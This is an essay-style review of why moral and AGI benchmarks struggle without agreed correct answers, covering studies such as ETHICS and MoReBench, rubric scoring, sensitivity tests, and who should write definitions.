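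Philosophers' moral dilemmas are also hard to score against one correct label because, according to LaCroix and Luccioni, they have "no right answer, by design". Philosophers invented them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the man. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 37 used artificial dilemmas.

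A utilitarian who is also a moral realist will say that the right answer is to push, so "no right answer" is too strong unless we already doubt realism. Whether or not realism is true, no answer key would satisfy both the utilitarian and the Kantian. Researchers can still use dilemmas to describe which considerations a model favours, as long as they don't score the answers.

In their last argument, LaCroix and Luccioni allow that realism might be true. An AI system in the world can face endlessly many situations, and no set of examples covers them all. Rare situations are the hardest to include and may be the ones where a mistake does the most harm. A chess program in an unfamiliar position can at worst lose the game, but a medical robot in an unfamiliar situation might kill someone.

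If a system makes no mistakes on 1,000 questions drawn at random from those it will face, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 0.3 per cent. That still allows nearly 3,000 mistakes in a million answers, and we know even less about kinds of question that were not in the sample. So no finite test can certify that a system will always act well. The same is true of driving tests and medical exams, which we still accept as measures of skill. This limit is a reason to be careful about what we infer from a good score, particularly when lives are at stake, but it doesn't show that the score measures nothing.

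### Can uncontroversial cases supply the answers?

One reply to LaCroix and Luccioni is that many moral questions are not in dispute. Hardly anyone, for example, thinks it is fine to kick a dog for fun. Even Snoswell and colleagues, who generally want to abandon ground truth, make an exception for extreme cases. Hendrycks and colleagues built ETHICS on this idea and found some evidence that its labels hold across cultures. They had ten English-speaking annotators in India judge each short commonsense story, and the majority verdict matched the original label for 93.9 per cent of the stories. They suspected that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches.

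That figure compares one majority with another, so it doesn't show how many individuals agreed. If 60 per cent of people in both countries condemned every act on the test, the two sets of labels would match perfectly. The original researchers had also removed the stories on which their annotators disagreed.

Still, the reply largely succeeds. A system that approves of kicking dogs has failed to know either moral truth or what nearly everyone accepts, and we can refuse to let it look after children without settling the debate about realism. A pass is much less informative than a failure, because a system can get every easy question right and still handle hard ones badly. Russo and colleagues point out that people probably want advice most when opinion is divided, since they already know what to do in clear cases, such as whether to steal sweets from a toddler. In 2020, the models that Hendrycks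 and colleagues tested struggled even to tell divisive stories from clear-cut ones. Given one story of each kind, the best model would have picked out the divisive one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

A label can also be wrong even if people widely agree on it, just as the silver-spoon test for poisonous mushrooms would be unreliable even if a whole village trusted it.

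### Can a realist accept imperfect labels?

Realists can reply that labels don't have to be perfect. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves report that labelling errors average 3.3 per cent across some of the most commonly used AI datasets, and researchers still learn something from tests with those datasets. Suppose a moral test has two possible answers to each question, and 10 per cent of its labels are wrong at random. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 82 per cent, because it would match 90 per cent of the correct labels and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time would score 74 per cent. Both scores are too low, but the better model still scores higher.

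This is a good answer to the claim that a moral benchmark is impossible if realism is true, but it depends on labelling errors being roughly random, and moral errors often aren't. Suppose eating meat is wrong, and 10 of a test's 100 questions are about meat. If the annotators all enjoy meat and mislabel those 10 questions as a result, a model that shares their mistake scores 100 per cent, while a model that answers every question correctly scores 90. Adding annotators from the same population would only make the wrong labels look more reliable.

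Researchers who suspect that someone has labelled a wolf as a dog can look at the photograph again or ask a zoologist. To correct the labels about meat, they would have to decide whether Jane or Eric was right, and they can't use the test to decide that.

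## How to define and test contested terms without agreement on values

Suppose a hospital's managers want to buy a chatbot to answer patients' questions. They can't wait for Jane and Eric to agree about meat, or for philosophers to agree about what makes an act right. They also can't find out whether the chatbot is morally good from a test with one correct label per question, but they can learn a lot about it if they specify more exactly what they want to know. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. All of them still depend on a judgment about what matters, though usually a narrower one that is easier to see.

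### Replacing the word

The managers could ask whether the chatbot does particular things instead of whether it is ethical. For example, they could hire actors to pose as relatives and ask for a patient's test results, then count how often the chatbot reveals them. A utilitarian and a Kantian on the hospital's board may disagree about why confidentiality matters, but they can accept the same count.

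This also works for "intelligent". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee. People who disagree about whether physical skill is part of intelligence can still agree about whether the machine made coffee. If it passes, we can just say it can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

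Somebody still has to choose what to test. If the managers check for leaks but never check whether the chatbot talks frightened patients out of treatment they need, they have treated confidentiality as more important, perhaps without noticing. Some replacement words are also thick concepts. A nurse may think it deceptive to tell a dying man he looks better today, while a doctor thinks it is kind. They could replace "deceives" with "says something that contradicts the patient's records", which both would apply the same way. But a chatbot can mislead a patient badly using only true statements, so the more precise wording leaves out some of what they cared about.

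The method fails if somebody adds up the results and calls the total an ethics score, because the total needs weights, and choosing them requires a value judgment. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a similar problem in "Levels of AGI", a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind. "Levels of AGI" aims to provide a common language for comparing systems, but it leaves out physical tasks without explaining why and calls for tests of things that people value for more than their economic worth. These choices may be sensible, but they go well beyond agreeing on a vocabulary.

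### Stipulating a definition for a purpose

People can't always drop a contested term, because a law or contract may already use it. They can then define it more precisely for a stated purpose, as zoologists did with "fish". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies this idea to AGI and considers four purposes. People who only want a common vocabulary can tolerate a vague definition. Forecasters need something they can track over time. Regulators who want early warning of danger should accept some false alarms. Anyone who has to settle a public claim that AGI has arrived needs a test that independent judges would apply the same way.

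Different purposes can justify different definitions of the same word. Suppose a regulator inspects any system that scores at least 60 on some test, while two companies agree that a payment falls due when a system scores 90. A system that scores 75 has reached the regulator's threshold but not the companies'. They don't disagree about any fact, and neither has made a mistake. The choice of threshold depends on a value judgment about which errors are worse. The regulator may choose a low one because missing a danger could kill people, while a needless inspection wastes money.

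Explication goes wrong when people use the resulting definition for a purpose it wasn't designed for. In an example that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar define "artificial capable intelligence" by the ability to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. An investor may find that definition useful, but a machine could pass the test through fraud or a lucky bet, and passing doesn't show that it can be trusted with a patient.

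The unfamiliar name at least makes that mistake less tempting, but "ethical" is a familiar word. The hospital's managers could define an ethical chatbot as one that follows the hospital's code of conduct. Patients who read on a poster that the chatbot is ethical will still think that it acts well, even if the small print defines the word differently, so the poster should say that the chatbot follows the code.

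### Declared values and named theories

Speaking of values instead of ethics, as LaCroix and Luccioni prefer, would have a similar effect. Values always belong to somebody, so researchers would have to say which values they mean and whose. They could then report that a chatbot's answers match those of 500 adults in Nairobi, or follow a particular nursing code, and readers who reject the code could still accept the finding.

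The main weakness of a test like this is that it measures conformity to declared values, which may be bad. A chatbot that perfectly followed a slaveholders' code would get full marks. Somebody also has to choose whose values to declare, and a hospital's managers, nurses and patients might each propose a different code.

Even a well-chosen list of values may not predict how a system judges actual cases. Kierans and colleagues describe a study in which José Luiz Nunes and others gave language models two questionnaires, one about abstract values and one about concrete violations. The models' answers were consistent within each questionnaire but conflicted between the two. People who share a value can also reach different verdicts. A utilitarian and a Kantian may both care about harm, but the utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while the Kantian refuses to use a person merely as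 a means, however much harm that would prevent.

Researchers who disagree about values can still test whether a model applies a named moral theory correctly. Opponents of the theory can agree on the right answer, since a Kantian can work out what a utilitarian should say about a runaway trolley. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes 150 scenarios of this kind, covering five theories. On average, models scored 65.9 out of 100 on Kantian reasoning, 64.8 on Bentham's utilitarianism, 58.0 on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7 on Gauthier's theory of self-interested bargaining. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen more academic writing about the theories they did best on.

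The remaining choices are which theories to include and whose reading of them to accept. All five theories belong to the Western tradition, so a model that reasons well in Confucian terms gets no credit for it. Experts also disagree about what a theory implies. Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, but many modern Kantians think his theory allows the lie.

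Kierans and colleagues point out that every research team writes its own version of each moral theory. A model may therefore do well on one version of consequentialism and badly on another, and nobody can say what the difference means. They propose a shared record of each theory's commitments, including its principles, rules and typical patterns of reasoning, compiled with help from experts in several traditions. This would make results much easier to compare. It would not show which theory is right, and a record with one official reading of Kant could hide a dispute among Kantians.

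### Scoring the reasoning

Teachers often give good marks to a well-reasoned essay even when they reject its conclusion, and the main part of MoReBench applies this idea to AI. It contains 1,000 scenarios. Some involve everyday problems, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked, and others involve AI systems that have to act on their own. Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these scenarios. A second expert reviewed each set of criteria.

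The criteria cover whether a response identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, weighs the considerations against one another, gives useful guidance and avoids harmful advice. Each criterion has a weight from +1 to +3 if good responses should meet it, or from −1 to −3 if they should avoid it. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative ones gets 100, and one that does the reverse gets 0. A formula that fits this description is:

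score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

Scoring uses the weights without their minus signs, and a response earns the points for a negative criterion by not meeting it. Suppose the criteria for the unappealing meal are that the response considers the friend's feelings (+3), suggests a compromise such as eating a little (+2), and recommends mocking the food (−3). A response that considers the friend's feelings but suggests neither a compromise nor mockery gets 100 × (3 + 3) / 8 = 75.

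This method requires the experts to agree on what deserves consideration and how much, even if they disagree about whether to eat the meal, so their values enter through the criteria and weights. Of the experts, 54.7 per cent were from the United States and 28 per cent were from Britain or Canada. An expert from a culture where refusing food is a serious insult might have given the friend's feelings more weight or added a criterion about the host's honour.

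Chiu and colleagues checked whether their criteria favoured particular conclusions. For 30 cases, one group of experts wrote good arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote good arguments for the opposite one. The two groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, with a maximum of 1, and did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

The two groups' similar averages are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of neutrality than they seem. Even if the criteria had strongly favoured one side in every case, the averages would still have come out about equal, because the first group's side was random and each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the time. To find this bias, researchers would have to compare the opposing arguments case by case, ideally with several writers on each side.

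Chiu and colleagues tested models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models' written-out reasoning met about 81 per cent of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice but only 48 per cent of those on weighing considerations against one another. Smaller models often did better than larger ones from the same company, probably because they wrote more and so had more chances to meet a criterion.

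A second version of the score corrects for this by multiplying the original score by 1,000 and dividing by the model's average response length in characters. A model that averages 80 with 2,000-character responses then scores 40, while one that averages 50 with 1,000-character responses still scores 50. Kierans and colleagues object that this rewards models for meeting the criteria as briefly as possible without showing their reasoning. Choosing between thoroughness and brevity is another value judgment, and a patient in an emergency might choose differently from a student of ethics.

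Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reach a much more favourable verdict with newer models. They asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. The lists by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' criteria by weight, though the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68 and 71 on those cases. So the models could identify many considerations that they left out when giving advice.

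Zhu and Lazar also think that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific or combined two requirements, such as that a suggestion be both suitable and humane. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite any criterion that broke the benchmark's rule against tying criteria to one line of argument, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The rewriting changed 44 per cent of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

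Scores rose after two models revised the criteria, which shows how much the scores depend on wording. It is less clear that the new wording is better, since both of those models also took the test. With the revised criteria, GPT-5.4 scored 89.9 and Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0. Either small models reason about morality nearly as well as much larger ones, or the easier criteria no longer detect the difference. Zhu and Lazar add that people would have to be given the same task before anyone could say whether a score of 60 is better or worse than human.

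### Noticing what matters

Most test-makers pick out the relevant facts for the model, but patients writing to a hospital won't. One may write three paragraphs about parking before mentioning that she has stopped taking her heart pills because her son needs the money.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out the important facts for themselves. It divided moral reasoning into five tasks: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching an overall conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. Members of the public chose the better of two anonymous answers for each task.

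In the first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, none of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people on any task, and several did better. The second experiment used 12 new scenarios that included irrelevant details and avoided morally loaded words. Three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered in these scenarios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the weakest. The researchers estimated that the judges would prefer its answers to a person's only about 41 per cent of the time.

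The researchers compared the models with the best human answer to each scenario. The second set of scenarios was new as well as cluttered, and the models may have done better on the first set because they had seen those scenarios in training. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any task. Perhaps they are no better at moral reasoning. But a test that lets the public choose the better answer measures what the public finds persuasive, and judges without philosophical training may not reward what philosophers do well.

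Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, used no human judges. They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then asked again after adding a distracting story, irrelevant details or an unrelated conversation. A program measured how similar in meaning the two lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for a model's lists for unrelated cases. So the additions changed the models' lists much less than the 2025 study would suggest.

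This kind of test needs no answer key, but someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. The day of the week usually makes no moral difference, but it may matter a lot if a manager asks an observant Jewish nurse to work on a Saturday. A model can also be consistently wrong. If its lists always include a treatment's cost but never the pain it causes, they will be perfectly stable. The researchers accept that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient.

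### Accepting a range of answers

Another option is to judge whether a model's answer is reasonable rather than correct. Test-makers could list the acceptable answers for each case and mark a model down only for giving a different one. If a dying patient's family asks a chatbot not to reveal the diagnosis, for example, it might be acceptable for the chatbot to suggest asking the patient how much he wants to know or having a doctor talk to the family first. Inventing a different diagnosis would be unacceptable.

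Someone has to decide which answers fall within the acceptable range, and people who disagree about an answer often disagree about whether the other side's answer is reasonable. A range that is too narrow imposes one moral view again, while one that is too wide makes the test easy to pass by luck. If three out of four answers are acceptable, a model that picks at random will score 75 per cent on average. A range therefore works best for detecting systems that do something nearly everyone rejects.

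Test-makers can learn more by changing the case and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities recommend this in a roadmap for evaluating moral competence that *Nature* published in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at a co-author's university, lying to one's spouse is normally wrong but usually fine as part of planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. By varying both kinds of detail, researchers can see which ones affect a model's answer.

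Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing whether a model gives appropriate answers for appropriate reasons:

- The facsimile problem is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without doing any. They recommend new questions designed to catch this, and asking the same question in several formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to a multiple-choice question and an open-ended version of it.
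- Moral multidimensionality means that a moral judgment can depend on many interacting features of a case, which a model must distinguish from irrelevant ones.
- Pluralism means that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so one set of acceptable answers may not suit everyone.

Looking inside a model doesn't yet solve the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers can trace some causal links in smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes looking for structural signs of competence instead of comparing models with people.

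*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the third obstacle differently, as the risk that a model answers from several incompatible moral standpoints instead of a stable one. A good test has to distinguish this instability from adaptation to local expectations. The chatbot may be adapting well if it gives different advice about a diagnosis in Seoul and in Oslo because families there expect different things, but it is unstable if it gives the same patient different advice because she rephrased her question.

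A chatbot can also adapt too much. If it follows local opinion everywhere, it will do so even in a town where people think wives shouldn't see their own medical records. So a test of adaptation also needs a list of things that no local norm can excuse, and people will disagree about what belongs on it.

Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a global initiative to develop separate tests for different cultures. Kierans and colleagues want a single shared record of moral theories. The two proposals could work together, since a local test can show whether people in Seoul would accept a piece of advice, and the record could show whether a Kantian argument for it is valid. But neither proposal covers what a model should do when local opinion and a valid argument conflict.

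### Who writes the definition

All of these methods require somebody to make choices. If a company defined "ethical chatbot", tested its own product, announced that it had passed and could change the rules afterwards, the hospital's managers would have good reason to be suspicious, even if each step looked sensible.

Aguilera Briones proposes a way to examine such arrangements for definitions of AGI. It has two parts, and the first rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

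- Can competent judges turn it into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth across areas fixed in advance?
- Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify whom or what to compare the system with?
- Does the test mean the same thing over time?

The second part is an audit of the people behind the definition. It records who wrote the definition, who may revise it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, and whether outsiders can check or appeal verdicts. The audit gives no score, because a definition can be true even if its author profits from it.

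The table shows the ratings of five families of definitions, each represented by one example.

| What the definition counts | Testable | Breadth | Goal-setting | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on a scale of levels (Google DeepMind) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
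| A human-like profile of abilities (the ten-ability definition) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones then applies the definitions to a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Nobody made the claim in exactly those words, but it resembles many from 2023 to 2025. Outperforming an adult on many tasks could be enough only under the performance definition, and only if the chosen tasks are broad enough. The ten-ability definition also compares systems with a well-educated adult, but it requires them to match that adult on every ability, and current systems had severe gaps in long-term memory. They also fell short on the scale of levels and on learning efficiency. Judging them by the definition based on replacing paid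 work would require evidence about jobs.

The claim therefore combines a demanding comparison, the well-educated adult, with an easy requirement, success at many tasks. Its defenders can reply that the stricter definitions require too much. Aguilera Briones thinks this is a legitimate argument, but that people should openly treat it as a dispute about which definition to use.

The framework has a serious limitation, which Aguilera Briones acknowledges: one person chose the definitions, grouped them, wrote the claim and gave all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second person would give the same ratings. The evidence about AI systems also comes from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved 24 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The verdict on learning efficiency needs another look now that GPT-6 Astra has done so well on the successor to those puzzles. The five criteria suit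 settling public claims, but a regulator who wanted early warning might care much more about a test's sensitivity than its stability.

### Public participation

The audit can reveal that a company controls a definition, but it can't determine who should control it instead. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more democratic and participatory ways of deciding which kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. They argue that if large companies alone decide, power rather than legitimacy will determine which values prevail. Under this approach, the hospital's patients would help choose what to test the chatbot for. They might well think of something the managers had missed, such as whether it is patient with people who type slowly.

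Aguilera Briones relies more on public institutions. A country can reasonably adopt a foreign definition of AGI as long as it can examine the definition, help revise it, certify systems itself and abandon the definition if it proves harmful. Giving control to a ministry or a favoured national company would only change who had captured the definition, so citizens also need ways to challenge it, including in court. This is slower than asking a group of patients, but it gives outsiders a remedy when a decision goes wrong. The global initiative that Haas and colleagues suggest would give more cultures a say, though someone would have to decide who represents each culture, including its dissidents.

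Participation can fail because the people who come to meetings may be unusually healthy, confident or angry. Their answers may also depend on when they are asked. In the American deliberative poll of 2019, voters' views on policy changed a good deal over one weekend but had mostly changed back ten months later. If a panel of patients did the same, the managers would have to choose between the weights it gave just after the meeting and those it gave months later.

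There is also a more general objection:

1. Any procedure for choosing a definition needs rules about who takes part and how they decide.
2. People disagree about those rules because they have different values.
3. So no procedure can settle on a definition any more legitimately than one person can by imposing their own values.

The first two claims are true. Even a majority vote assumes that everyone's opinion should count equally, which some people reject. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because people who disagree about an outcome often agree about a procedure. The utilitarian and the Kantian on the hospital's board can both accept a vote on what to test, especially if they can reopen the question next year. Nearly everyone would also prefer a vote to letting the seller write the test, mark it and keep the results secret. We can reject that arrangement without having found an ideal one.

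The objection is much stronger when the rules exclude those with the most at stake. For example, a panel representative of the town could decide whether the hospital's chatbot may recommend bacon, but pigs would have no say in the decision. Someone could speak for them, but the panel would have to decide how much weight to give that person's vote, and Jane and Eric would disagree about that too.
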